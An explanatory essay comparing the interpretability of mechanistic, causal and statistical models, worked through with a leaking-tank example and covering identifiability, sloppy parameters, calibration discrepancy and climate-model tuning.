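# Interpretability from physics-based to data-driven models: what each kind of model lets a reader inspect, and at what cost

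## The scale from physics to data, and what it means to read a model

A scientific model is a simplified, usually mathematical description of a system that lets people predict how the system will behave without testing it. Some models are built from known physical mechanisms, some from assumptions about cause and effect, and some from recorded data alone. Interpretability is how well a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output and connect the model's parts to existing knowledge of the system.

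A leaking water tank is simple enough to model in all of these ways. Water runs in from a tap at a steady rate and runs out through a hole near the bottom, faster when the tank is fuller. One equation describes it:

dV/dt = p − kV

Here V is the volume of water in litres, t is the time in minutes, and dV/dt is the rate at which the volume changes. The inflow p is 2 litres a minute. The leak rate k is 0.1 per minute, so the hole drains water at a rate of a tenth of the current volume per minute. When the tank holds 10 litres, the tap adds 2 litres a minute and the hole drains 1, so the volume rises. At 30 litres the hole drains 3 litres a minute and the volume falls. The two flows balance when kV equals p, at V = p/k = 20 litres, and the volume moves towards that level from above or below. If the tank starts empty, it holds about 12.6 litres after ten minutes and about 19 after thirty.

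An equation like this, which gives a rate of change instead of a value, is a differential equation. Adding up the changes from moment to moment gives the volume at a later time. The numbers p and k are parameters, which stay fixed while V changes. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model broadly, as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of parameters. Nobody needs to be able to write the function down, and in particle physics and cosmology it often exists only as the output of a long simulation.

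Fitting, which machine-learning researchers call training, means choosing the parameters so that the model agrees with measurements. Someone who knows the tap's flow but has never examined the hole could start with an empty tank, read 12.6 litres off the gauge after ten minutes, and try values of k until the computed curve passes through that reading. Gambhir and colleagues count the fitting procedure as part of the model. This hardly matters for the tank, but it matters for a large neural network because the procedure steers the network towards some solutions, typically smooth ones, and away from others that match the data equally well.

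### Predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

People put three kinds of question to a model, and the tank has an example of each.

The gauge reads 15 litres, and nobody has touched the tap or the hole. We can predict that it will read about 17 litres in five minutes, assuming nothing changes.

Now someone opens the tap to 3 litres a minute. The tank will settle at 3/0.1, or 30 litres. Opening the tap is an intervention, usually written do(p = 3) to show that someone set the inflow from outside rather than just observing it at that value.

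The last kind, the counterfactual, is about a particular occasion. Suppose that last Tuesday the tank settled at 16 litres with the tap at 2. Where would it have settled that day with the tap at 3? A level of 16 litres implies that the leak was running at 2/16, or 0.125 per minute, perhaps because some grit had washed out of the hole. At that leak rate the tank would have settled at 24 litres, not 30. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a medical version: a patient received treatment A and got worse, so what would have happened under treatment B, all else being equal? The failure of A is evidence about the patient, since it may point to a rare condition that B would have cured. Giving B now might not have the same effect, because A may have changed the patient. They also note that nobody can observe a counterfactual, and that some writers reject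 such statements as unscientific for that reason. Nobody can check the 24 litres for Tuesday, but the leak rate used to calculate it can be checked if somebody measured it.

A model can do very well on the first kind of question and fail on the second. Suppose the inflow varies between 1 and 3 litres a minute, and an observer records only the outflow and the volume once the tank has settled. In a settled tank the outflow equals the inflow, so the records show 10 litres at an outflow of 1, 20 at an outflow of 2, and 30 at 3. The rule "volume equals ten times outflow" fits perfectly. Then someone drills the hole wider, and k doubles to 0.2. With the tap at 2, the settled outflow is still 2 litres a minute, so the rule still gives 20 litres, but the tank now holds 10. The differential equation gives the right volume once k is changed. The rule has no number for the hole, and the observer could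 not have learned from the old records that it would fail. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) compares this sort of knowledge to the Oracle of Delphi, whose forecasts were accurate but whose clients often met with disaster because they did not understand them.

### Four kinds of model

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. The mechanistic model is at the top, with equations that represent the processes producing the behaviour. The structural causal model is next. It has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A causal graphical model keeps the arrows from cause to effect but uses probabilities instead of equations. A statistical model is only a probability distribution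 over the variables.

| Kind of model | Predicts when conditions stay the same | Predicts under distribution shift or intervention | Answers counterfactual questions | Gives physical insight | Can be learned from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Structural causal model | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Causal graphical model | yes | yes | no | ? | ? |
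| Statistical model | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Distribution shift, in the second column, is a change between the conditions of fitting and the conditions of use, such as the drilled hole.

The tank can be modelled at every row of the table. Its differential equation is the mechanistic model. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019), which printed the same table earlier, calls sets of such equations the "gold standard" for physical phenomena, partly because a reader can see the causal structure in them. The quantities on the right-hand side are the ones that affect the volume at the next moment. A structural causal model of the tank might be V := p/k, with k varying a little from day to day as the noise term. It still gives the settled volume for any tap setting and allows counterfactual reasoning about last Tuesday, but it no longer shows how long the tank takes to settle. A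 causal graphical model would have an arrow from the tap to the volume and a spread of likely volumes for each setting. That is enough to predict the effect of an intervention, but the table has "no" under counterfactuals because the model can't carry Tuesday's particular leak over into an imagined Tuesday. The observer's rule about outflow belongs in the bottom row.

The question mark in the top row under "learned from data" reflects current practice, in which a differential equation "usually requires an intelligent human to come up with it", in Schölkopf's words. Algorithms that search for equations in data exist, though researchers disagree over whether the short equations they return are interpretable. The question marks in the two causal rows reflect a more basic difficulty, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate with invented data on two genes, both equally correlated with some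 trait. Switching off the first gene lowers the trait, because the gene causes it, but switching off the second does nothing, because a common cause drives both the gene and the trait. Passive recordings alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however many there are. A causal model therefore requires more than the records, such as an experiment, measurements from several different environments, or an assumption about the form of the equations.

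Causal models have question marks under "physical insight" because they leave out physical detail on purpose, and whether they still give insight depends on which variables they keep. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that one can derive a structural causal model from differential equations for a system at equilibrium, but only if suitable high-level variables exist, which "may well be the exception rather than the rule". The volume of a tank is such a variable. In medicine, where mechanistic models are usually lacking, the right variables are often unclear.

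The answers in the top row are also all "yes" only if the equations capture the mechanisms, a condition Schölkopf and colleagues state in a footnote. An equation that merely fits a system's past behaviour can look just like a physical law and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

### Models that sit awkwardly on the scale

Neural networks, as ordinarily used, belong in the bottom row. They are flexible functions with many parameters, fitted to predict one thing from others. Probabilistic graphical models, which factor a joint probability distribution along a graph, also count as statistical in the scheme of Schölkopf and colleagues unless someone has grounds for reading the arrows causally. In that case they move up a row, although the diagram may be identical.

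Physics-informed networks have no row. They are neural networks with a penalty for violating a known equation, and *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of machine-learning practice in physics, gives the quantity that training minimises as

L = L_data + λ L_phys

The first term measures the mismatch with the data, the second measures the violation of the equation, and λ sets how heavily the violation counts. A network for the tank would take in a time and return a volume, and the second term would grow whenever the slope of its output differed from p − kV. In principle, the penalty allows such a network to extrapolate beyond its training data, which purely data-driven models generally cannot do, but the review adds that users should always validate the extrapolation. *HAPI-EP* (2026), a paper on computer models of the heart's electrical activity, classifies these networks as "gray-box" but says the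 network inside "essentially remains a black-box model". That seems right for the tank, because the leak rate appears in the penalty during training but a reader cannot find it in the finished network.

The scale is not a strict ranking either, since the last column of the table runs the opposite way from the rest. Physics does not always supply a causal direction. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) gives the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas but has no causal direction. Whether pressure responds to volume or volume to pressure depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Kalinin argues that causal direction exists while a system is settling and disappears at equilibrium. The tank behaves in the same way. While it fills, the tap and the hole determine the volume. Once it has settled, only p = kV remains,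 which can be solved for any of the three quantities. If a float valve keeps the tank at 20 litres and the hole is then drilled wider, the inflow rises from 2 litres a minute to 4. The equation V := p/k would have the causal direction backwards, because it treats the volume as the effect. So a true physical law may be less useful for planning an intervention than a rough causal sketch with its arrows in the right places.

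Causal models can also be opaque. A post on Columbia University's Statistical Modeling blog, *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), describes studies that estimate the size of a treatment's effect with a black-box regression and then model how the effect spreads from one unit to the next as a process. Such a model is causal, but a reader can inspect only part of it. One commenter adds that every model contains some black boxes, because every model is a deliberate simplification. The tank's k is an example, since it combines the width of the hole, its shape and the viscosity of the water into one number.

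### Structural transparency and scientific content

The table has no column for interpretability. The closest is "Physical insight", which combines two properties that Gambhir and colleagues separate. Structural transparency is how far a reader can follow how a model gets from input to output. Scientific content is how far a reader can match the model's parts to existing knowledge of the system. Gambhir and colleagues call the first "interpretability" and the second "explainability", but note that physicists often use these words interchangeably, so the longer names are less ambiguous.

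Structural transparency depends on a model's form. Newton's law of gravity is equally easy to follow whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or equals 1, and the tank equation is no harder to follow with k at 0.7. Scientific content depends on something outside the model. Without a key to its letters, the tank equation would be just as transparent but have no scientific content. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (Bürkner, Scholz and Radev, 2022) draws a related distinction for Bayesian models, which express uncertainty about their parameters as probabilities. Such a model may match the statistical pattern of the data, the structure of whatever generated the data, or both. Its parameters correspond to hidden properties of the real system only if the structure matches, and the observer's rule about outflow matched only the pattern.

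The two properties can combine in four ways. Newtonian gravity and the tank equation have both properties. Gambhir and colleagues also include shallow decision trees and simple linear models in this group, at least in some cases.

Transparency without content is fairly common. A cubic polynomial in time, fitted to the tank's first half hour, is one example. Anyone can compute its value at any moment, but none of its coefficients stands for the tap or the hole. Classical science has models like this too. Cosmologists use short formulas to describe how dark matter thins out away from the centre of a halo, the clump of dark matter around a galaxy. Every parameter in these formulas has a visible effect on the curve, but cosmologists cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

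According to Gambhir and colleagues, content generally cannot exist without some degree of transparency, because a reader has to pick out some part or behaviour of a model before connecting it to anything. Their borderline case is a surrogate, a fast model trained to reproduce the outputs of a slower simulator. Its inner workings stay opaque, but they count it as explainable as long as its users understand its range of validity and its failures in terms of the original physics. This is consistent with their claim if "some degree" of transparency is read broadly enough to include probing the surrogate from outside to see how it responds, which makes the claim weaker than it sounds. Most of the scientific content in such a case is in the simulator.

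The remaining combination is neither, and their example is a proprietary language model that its users cannot inspect. They also list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is odd, because they later explain that AlphaFold draws on the shared mutation histories of neighbouring parts of a protein, which is scientific content by their own definition.

The scheme rests on what Gambhir and colleagues call their fundamental axiom, that learned models "are no different than classical models, except in size". Newton's law has a fitted parameter, and a neural network is the same sort of object with millions of them. The axiom is a useful reminder that opacity is not peculiar to neural networks, as the dark-matter formulas show. But it is incomplete, because a small model can fail too. The rule "volume equals ten times outflow" has one parameter, fewer than the tank equation, and it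 still failed when someone drilled the hole wider. Kalinin's complaint that nothing in a fitted predictor distinguishes cause from effect also applies at any size. Gambhir and colleagues could rightly reply that the rule lacks scientific content, but then the rule differs from the tank equation mainly in content rather than size.

A model's readability also depends on the reader. Gambhir and colleagues accept this and warn against treating their own rankings as definitive. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) tries to isolate the part that depends on the reader by splitting the length of an explanation into a structural cost and an alignment cost. The structural cost depends only on the model, so it is the same for every reader, while the alignment cost grows with the gap between what the model's components mean and how the reader already thinks about the system.

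This suggests a thesis to test against each kind of model: a model is easier to interpret when its parts stand for parts of the world that someone can check and change separately. The tank equation meets this condition. If a bucket held under the leak collects 2 litres in a minute while the tank stands at 20 litres, dividing 2 litres per minute by 20 litres gives k. Enlarging the leak with a drill changes k but not p. In the cubic polynomial, the same drilling alters several coefficients at once, and no measurement on the tank corresponds to any one of them.

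Causal researchers call the second half of the condition modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates it with a garden, where turning on a hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it. Schölkopf traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 assumed that changing one equation in a system leaves the others as they were. Modularity also affects whether a model will work in a new place. Among Austrian weather stations, altitude and average temperature are correlated because height makes the air colder. Switzerland has a different mix of altitudes, so the overall pattern in its data differs, but the effect of height on temperature should be much the same. A model that keeps that effect as a separate part can reuse it for Switzerland.

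The thesis could fail. Modularity is an assumption about the world, and some systems may not divide neatly into separate parts. If the leak also fed the pump that supplied the tap, drilling the hole would change both p and k. Even a model with separate parts may be hard to read as a whole. Gambhir and colleagues regard a detailed simulation of the cosmos under Newtonian gravity as fully explainable because every force in it is known, yet physicists still find it hard to explain from those forces why a particular galaxy has its shape.

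## Mechanistic models: what equations show and what they hide

The tank equation is short enough for a reader to check every part. V is the state, the quantity that the equation tracks over time. The parameter p is in litres per minute and k is in "per minute", so kV is also in litres per minute and can be subtracted from p. If somebody had typed p − k by mistake, the units would not match, and a reader could find the error without running the model.

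Each term also stands for a process, which allows a check on the bookkeeping. Suppose a second tank stands under the first and catches everything that leaks out. Its volume is W and its own leak rate is h:

dV/dt = p − kV

dW/dt = kV − hW

The term kV is subtracted in the equation for the tank the water leaves and added in the equation for the tank it enters. Adding the two equations cancels it, so the total volume changes at the rate p − hW, the inflow at the top minus the outflow at the bottom. If the modeller had entered different values of k in the two equations, water would appear or vanish between the tanks, and a reader could spot the mistake because the terms would not cancel in the sum.

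A reader can also see from these lines what affects what. Schölkopf and colleagues write a general system as dx/dt = f(x), where x is the list of all the states, and then rearrange it:

x(t + dt) = x(t) + dt · f(x(t))

The state a moment from now is the present state plus a small step, and f gives the direction and size of that step. If f does not vary too abruptly, a standard theorem guarantees that each starting point has only one solution, at least for a short time. To find the causes of a variable, a reader checks which states appear in its line. V appears in the line for W, so the upper tank affects the lower one, but pouring water into the lower tank does not affect the upper, because W is absent from the line for V. This method works only if the derivative stands alone on the left. The form V = (p − dV/dt)/k has the same solutions, but reading it the same way would suggest that the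 volume responds to its own rate of change.

Biologists build models in the same way. Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, go term by term through the Lotka–Volterra equations for a prey population x, such as squirrels, and a predator population y, such as foxes. With m for the foxes' death rate, the equations are:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my

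If there are x squirrels and y foxes, squirrels breed at the rate ax and foxes eat them at the rate bxy. Foxes increase at the rate cxy, in proportion to the food they catch, and die at the rate my. The product xy reflects the chance that a fox and a squirrel meet. Each population appears in the other's equation, so each affects the other. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues stress that the mathematics becomes causal only when somebody maps each term onto a real process.

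### An intervention as an edit to one term

If each term stands for one process, a modeller can represent a change to that process by changing only that term and solving the equations again. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) gives two examples from cell biology. A drug that inhibits an enzyme changes one rate constant, and knocking out a gene removes a term.

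Suppose someone plugs half of the hole in the original tank, so that k falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per minute. The tap still runs at 2 litres a minute and the tank starts at its old level of 20 litres. The edited equation is

dV/dt = 2 − 0.05V

At the start the tap adds 2 litres a minute and the leak removes 1, so the volume rises by 1 litre a minute. It stops rising when the leak rate, 0.05V, equals 2 litres a minute, at V = 40 litres.

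To find the path, let G = 40 − V be the distance still to go. G shrinks exactly as fast as V grows, so

dG/dt = −(2 − 0.05V) = −0.05(40 − V) = −0.05G

A quantity that loses a fixed fraction of itself per minute decays exponentially. G starts at 20, which gives G = 20e^(−0.05t), and therefore

V(t) = 40 − 20e^(−0.05t)

After ten minutes the exponential is about 0.607 and the tank holds about 27.9 litres. It holds about 35.5 litres after thirty minutes and 39 after an hour. A reader can check the calculus by using the step formula with steps of one minute. The volume goes from 20 to 21, then to 21.95, and reaches 28.0 after ten steps. Shorter steps bring the answer closer to 27.9.

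Changing that one number both raises the level at which the water settles and slows its approach to that level. The remaining distance halves about every 7 minutes with the original hole and about every 14 minutes with the partly plugged one.

An edit can also show where a term stops applying. Setting y to zero correctly represents removing all the foxes, and it leaves dx/dt = ax, under which the squirrel population grows forever. But the term ax describes breeding only while food is plentiful, and without foxes the squirrels would soon run short of food.

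### Producing an effect and making a difference to it

Asgari-Targhi and colleagues use such equations to distinguish two ideas of cause. In the mechanistic idea, which they also call productive continuity, a cause starts a sequence of events, each bringing about the next, that ends in the effect. In the difference-making idea, a cause is something that would change the effect if it were changed. The same event is usually a cause in both senses. When Suzy throws a rock that flies through the air and breaks a window, her throw starts the sequence that ends in the break, and without it the window would have stayed whole.

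They disagree if her friend Billy was standing by, ready to throw his own rock if she did not. Suzy's rock still breaks the window, but her throw makes no difference to whether it breaks. Genes with backups behave like this, and so would a tank with a reserve tap that opens whenever the main one closes. Someone who shut the main tap would see no change in the level and might conclude that the tap was irrelevant, though every litre in the tank had come through it. An equation with a term for each tap shows which one is running and why the other would take over. Dependence can also exist where nothing passes from cause to effect, as when plugging the hole raises the tank to 40 litres without adding any water.

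Asgari-Targhi and colleagues think that science relies too heavily on statistical evidence that one thing makes a difference to another, and that ideally an understanding of mechanism should back every causal claim. Their main example is the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere, which is a million degrees or more, about 200 times hotter than the layer below it. One theory attributes the heating to magnetic field lines that twist and reconnect, another to waves travelling up along them. A statistical study of 48 active regions found that hot emission tended to be brighter where magnetic flux was emerging or cancelling. This seems to favour reconnection, but it doesn't account for hot regions with simple magnetic fields and cooler regions with complex ones. Researchers used differential equations for the plasma's velocity and magnetic field to include waves and turbulence as well, and some of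 the results matched observations. This makes wave heating a serious candidate, but a model built to include waves cannot show that they cause most of the heating, and the source of the energy is still uncertain.

Asgari-Targhi and colleagues' example from medicine is less convincing. In the Seven Countries Study, Ancel Keys followed 12,763 middle-aged men and found a correlation between saturated fat and death from heart disease. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues contrast this with John Yudkin's laboratory work on how the body handles sugar, and add that a later re-analysis of Keys's data found a closer correlation with sugar than with fat. That re-analysis is also statistical, so the example shows the danger of choosing the wrong variables at least as much as it supports mechanistic models. They also praise a careful statistical study of hormone therapy that used medical records to imitate a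 randomised trial, and they say their complaint is about the balance between the two methods, not which is better.

Asgari-Targhi and colleagues also address a philosophical objection, which they attribute to Carrillo and Knuuttila, that many abstract dynamical models do not divide into parts and activities but explain through overall patterns of behaviour. They reply that the Lotka–Volterra equations do divide in this way, as does the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, whose terms correspond to measurable properties of the cell membrane. Their reply works for those models, but in making it they concede that being a differential equation is not enough to make a model mechanistic.

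### Equations that fit without the mechanism

Schölkopf and colleagues name two ways for an equation to fit a system's behaviour and still miss the mechanism. One is an unobserved common cause. Suppose the pipe that feeds the tank has a second branch, which delivers the same flow to a small bucket with a large hole. The bucket's leak rate is 2 per minute, so at an inflow of 2 litres a minute it holds 1 litre. If the supply varies slowly, the inflow is always close to 2B, where B is the volume in the bucket. An observer who can see both gauges but not the pipe could write

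dV/dt = 2B − 0.1V

This equation predicts the tank very well and has the derivative alone on the left. Read causally, it means that the bucket feeds the tank, but emptying the bucket would show that it doesn't.

The other way is coarse-graining, which replaces detailed variables with a summary. Suppose two tanks each have an inflow of 2 litres a minute. One leaks at a rate of 0.1 per minute and settles at 20 litres, and the other leaks at 0.2 per minute and settles at 10. A modeller who records only the totals sees 30 litres and an outflow of 4 litres a minute, and concludes that outflow is about 0.133 times the total volume. If someone then pours in 6 litres, this formula predicts 0.8 litres a minute of extra outflow. The actual increase is 0.6 if the water goes into the first tank and 1.2 if it goes into the second. No single prediction is correct for "add 6 litres to the total" because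 the total doesn't specify which tank receives the water.

Past records may not reveal either mistake. According to van Aalst and colleagues, a good fit is weak evidence for a mechanism, because many different models may fit equally well, but a bad fit is strong evidence against it. A bad fit could also mean that another of the model's assumptions is wrong, such as the assumption that the gauge works.

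### Parameters that the data leave open

Suppose now that the equation has the right form and only p and k are unknown. If the tank settles at 20 litres, p and k could be 2 and 0.1, 4 and 0.2, or 1 and 0.05, because the settled level determines only the ratio p/k. *Think before you fit* (2025), a paper on systems biology, defines a model as identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different distributions of the data. It treats identifiability as something to check before designing an experiment, since estimates of unidentifiable parameters cannot safely inform a decision.

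Identifiability can fail for two reasons. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if even perfect measurements of the chosen kind could not determine its value, as with k in the settled tank. Taking more readings after the tank has settled does not help. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) explains that the remedy is to change the model or what one measures. For the tank, taking readings while it fills is enough because, starting from empty, the three pairs of values give different volumes after ten minutes (about 12.6, 17.3 and 7.9 litres).

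A parameter is practically non-identifiable if the available data are too few, too noisy or too badly timed to determine its value. If the observer of the filling tank arrives after an hour, they will find 19.95 litres with k = 0.1 and 20.00 litres with k = 0.2. That difference would be visible on a perfect gauge but not on one accurate to half a litre.

Hydrologists call a related problem equifinality, a term Keith Beven popularised in their field in 1993. Different parameter values, or even different model structures, produce similar simulations of the same river. *A calibration framework for high-resolution hydrological models* (2020) points out that this can happen even with perfect data and a perfect model, because many parameters interact. For example, evapotranspiration, the water that land returns to the air, is the sum of transpiration from plants, evaporation from the soil and evaporation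 from wet leaves. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) describes a model of the water and carbon cycles that researchers fit to the total but not to the three parts. Many splits reproduce the same total, much as many pairs of p and k give 20 litres.

Fitting to more kinds of measurement helps only partly. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) cites work by Her and Seong, who fitted a river model to high, low and seasonal flows together. This left far fewer acceptable parameter sets, but the model did not generalise better, and the uncertainty about individual parameters often grew. Beven and Freer proposed accepting the ambiguity instead. Their method, GLUE, keeps a collection of parameter sets that fit acceptably and uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty.

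### Sloppy models

Many parameters are neither fixed by the data nor completely open. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, measured how common this is in 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, cell division and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each one, the researchers defined a mismatch χ², the average squared change in the molecules' time courses when the parameters θ move away from their published values. They then calculated the matrix of second derivatives

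H_ij = ∂²χ² / ∂(log θ_i) ∂(log θ_j)

which describes how steeply the mismatch rises in each direction. The logarithms make a 10 per cent change count equally for every parameter, whatever its unit. The eigenvalues of the matrix give the steepness along its principal directions.

For the settled tank, the mismatch can be measured as the squared relative error in the level, (p/(20k) − 1)². The matrix then has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 corresponds to the direction in which p rises and k falls by the same percentage, which changes the level quickly. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction in which both rise by the same percentage, which does not change the level.

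Gutenkunst and colleagues call the steep directions stiff and the nearly flat ones sloppy. All 17 models were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The width of the region of near-equal fit is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so in those models the region was more than a thousand times longer in one direction than in another. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly, with no gap between important and unimportant directions, and most directions mixed many parameters, so a reader could not simply remove the unimportant parameters.

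More data of the usual kind would not have solved the problem. The researchers considered an ideal case in which each model was exactly right and there were a hundred data points for every parameter, with a 10 per cent error in each data point. In most of the models, many parameters still had an uncertainty of more than 100 per cent.

A sloppy model can still predict well. An earlier study fitted a 48-parameter model of growth-factor signalling to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter had a 95 per cent confidence interval spanning more than a factor of 50, but the model predicted the effects of interventions tightly enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. Measuring the parameters one by one would be a poor substitute for fitting, because the measurements would have to be very precise and a single badly known parameter could spoil the prediction.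 Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should concentrate on predictions rather than parameters, unless they want to know the reaction rates themselves. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, which describes a yeast cell, explicitly follows this advice.

The result is awkward for anyone who values mechanistic models because their parts can be read. The tank is a simple example. An observer who knows only that it settled at 20 litres can predict that halving k will bring it to 40, since this doubles p/k for every candidate pair. But the observer can't predict how fast the volume will rise. Ten minutes after the change, it is 27.9 litres if p = 2 and 32.6 if p = 4. The same data can therefore be enough to answer one question about an intervention but not another, and a list of fitted parameters does not show which questions can be answered.

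The advice also has limits. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) found that choosing new experiments to constrain the parameters can backfire. Different experiments depend on different mechanisms, so a new one may involve a detail the modeller left out, and the model then stops fitting. Published parameter values are not always well founded either. For most of the 17 models, the parameters were neither measured nor systematically fitted in the original publication. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Asgari-Targhi and colleagues that validation is an intrinsic part of mathematical modelling.

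### Fitted values and physical values

A parameter can be estimated precisely from data and still differ from its physical value. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency, which the machine approaches at low effort, is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the model to 11 observations at efforts between 2 and 6 gives β = 0.533, with an uncertainty of 0.023. With 91 observations the estimate is 0.528 and the uncertainty falls to 0.007, so more data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts observed. Between 0.1 and 2, unlimited data would give 0.605.

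The tank model has the same weakness. An outflow proportional to volume is reasonable for a slow seep through a narrow, clogged channel, but water leaving a clean hole in a straight-sided tank follows Torricelli's law, in which the flow grows with the square root of the depth. If such a tank drains 2 litres a minute when it holds 20 litres, it drains 1 litre a minute when it holds 5. Dividing outflow by volume gives k = 0.1 at 20 litres and 0.2 at 5 litres. So k has a unit and a meaning, and anyone can check it, but it is not a fixed property of the hole. Using k = 0.1 to predict the effect of opening the tap from 2 to 3 litres a minute gives a final volume of 30 litres, when this tank would actually settle at 45.

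Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), tried to deal with such errors by including them in the statistics. An observation z then has three parts:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulator's output with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy between simulator and reality, and ε is measurement error. Adding δ improves predictions within the range of the data, but even unlimited data would not determine θ, because for any value of θ some discrepancy function makes the fit perfect. Van Aalst and colleagues report Kennedy and O'Hagan's warning that calibrated parameters are best-fitting values, not estimates of the true physical ones. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) adds that a later method, which defines the "true" parameters as those that bring the model closest to reality, also usually fails to recover the physical values.

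O'Hagan's remedy is to add more knowledge about the error. For the machine, one can require the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to grow more negative as effort increases, because friction behaves this way. Predicting outside the range of the data requires the same sort of knowledge about conditions nobody has observed, which he calls "seriously challenging". He also distinguishes physical parameters from tuning parameters, which exist only to improve the fit. Nobody needs a true value for a tuning parameter, but both kinds of parameter look the same in a printed equation.

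Modellers often handle this ambiguity by reporting an ensemble, a set of models that fit equally well, along with the range of their predictions. Van Aalst and colleagues caution that disagreement among the models shows that the data do not settle the question, but agreement does not show that they do, because the models may all share the same mistake. For example, every linear model that fits a tank settled at 20 litres predicts that it will rise to 40 after someone blocks half the hole, but if the tank obeys Torricelli's law, it will rise to 80. Learned terms add a further difficulty because they can compensate for errors in the equations around them.

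### Large simulators

Climate models contain all of these problems. They solve equations for the movement of air and heat on a grid, but droplets, turbulence and convection are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas called parameterisations. In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, Paul and Proistosescu (2026) examined, for one atmosphere model, 31 of the adjustable numbers that govern convection, aerosols and the small-scale physics of clouds. One multiplies the rate at which raindrops collect cloud water. Its default is 1, and experts allow anything from 0.1 to 10. Modellers have often set such numbers by hand, trying a few combinations and keeping those that match observations.

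Paul and Proistosescu tested whether matching observations recovers the right parameter values. They used a version of the model that simulates a single column of air over the Southern Great Plains of the United States. They ran it with parameters they had chosen, treated the output as observations, and tried to recover the parameters. The best-fitting sets greatly reduced the mismatch but did not recover the true values. A Bayesian method, which does not select a single best set, did better, but only for some parameters. The test was easier than real calibration because they fitted the same model that had produced the data.

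This kind of tuning weakens the case for reading the model part by part. Each formula has a name and a stated job, but its numbers may be compensating for an error elsewhere, so correcting one formula could make the whole simulation worse. The argument from the tank was that a model is easier to interpret when someone can check and change its parts separately. A parameter tuned jointly with thirty others is therefore less readable than its label suggests. Ali Ahmadalipour, who writes a blog on AI in the earth sciences, makes a similar complaint in *The myth and reality of "physics-based" models in geosciences*. He notes that many rainfall models described as physics-based calculate how soil handles water with empirical formulas such as the SCS Curve Number, which researchers derived from limited field experiments and then extended by calibration.

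A simulator is still much easier to take apart than the atmosphere. A modeller can switch off a process, hold one formula fixed while varying another, or run a single column on its own, as Paul and Proistosescu did. These experiments can trace many errors to their sources, but they take a lot of computing. One study they cite ran 263 versions of a climate model for three years each under three scenarios, a total of 2,367 simulated years. A finding from one column may also not hold for the globe, where the columns interact.

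Correct small-scale physics would not remove the difficulty entirely, as the shapes of simulated galaxies show. Gambhir and colleagues' second example comes from particle physics, where quarks combine into larger particles such as protons. Physicists connect the basic laws to such patterns with what Gambhir and colleagues call "second-principles" models, simpler theories written in terms of the large-scale quantities. Heart researchers also use simpler models, because detailed models of cardiac cells are hard to analyse mathematically. Asgari-Targhi and colleagues describe using a model of a human heart cell that keeps only the main elements to study a possible mechanism of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. A reader can follow the simple model more easily, but needs evidence that the omitted details do not matter for the question at hand, and that evidence usually has to come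 from the detailed model or from experiment.

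## Structural causal models and causal graphs

Schölkopf and colleagues write the equation for each variable in a structural causal model as

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

A structural causal model writes each variable as X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i). PA_i is the list of the variable's direct causes, called its parents. The function f_i is fixed, and the noise term U_i stands for everything else that affects X_i. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. A complete model consists of the variables, their functions and a probability distribution for the noise terms. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. In the standard version the arrows never form a loop, so once the noise terms have values, a reader can work out every other variable in turn.

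Schölkopf and colleagues require the noise terms to be independent of one another. A dice game in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, shows why. Someone rolls two dice and records only their sum and their difference. A sum of 2 means both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But neither number affects the other, so writing down a false sum does not change the difference. The two numbers are related because both equations use the same dice. Bareinboim and colleagues allow for shared noise of this kind and draw it as a dashed two-headed arrow.

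A modeller represents a "hard" intervention by deleting one variable's equation and setting that variable to a constant. The other equations and the noise distribution stay the same, so modularity is part of the definition of a structural causal model. A "soft" intervention changes the variable's function or noise instead, as when someone plugs half of the hole in the tank.

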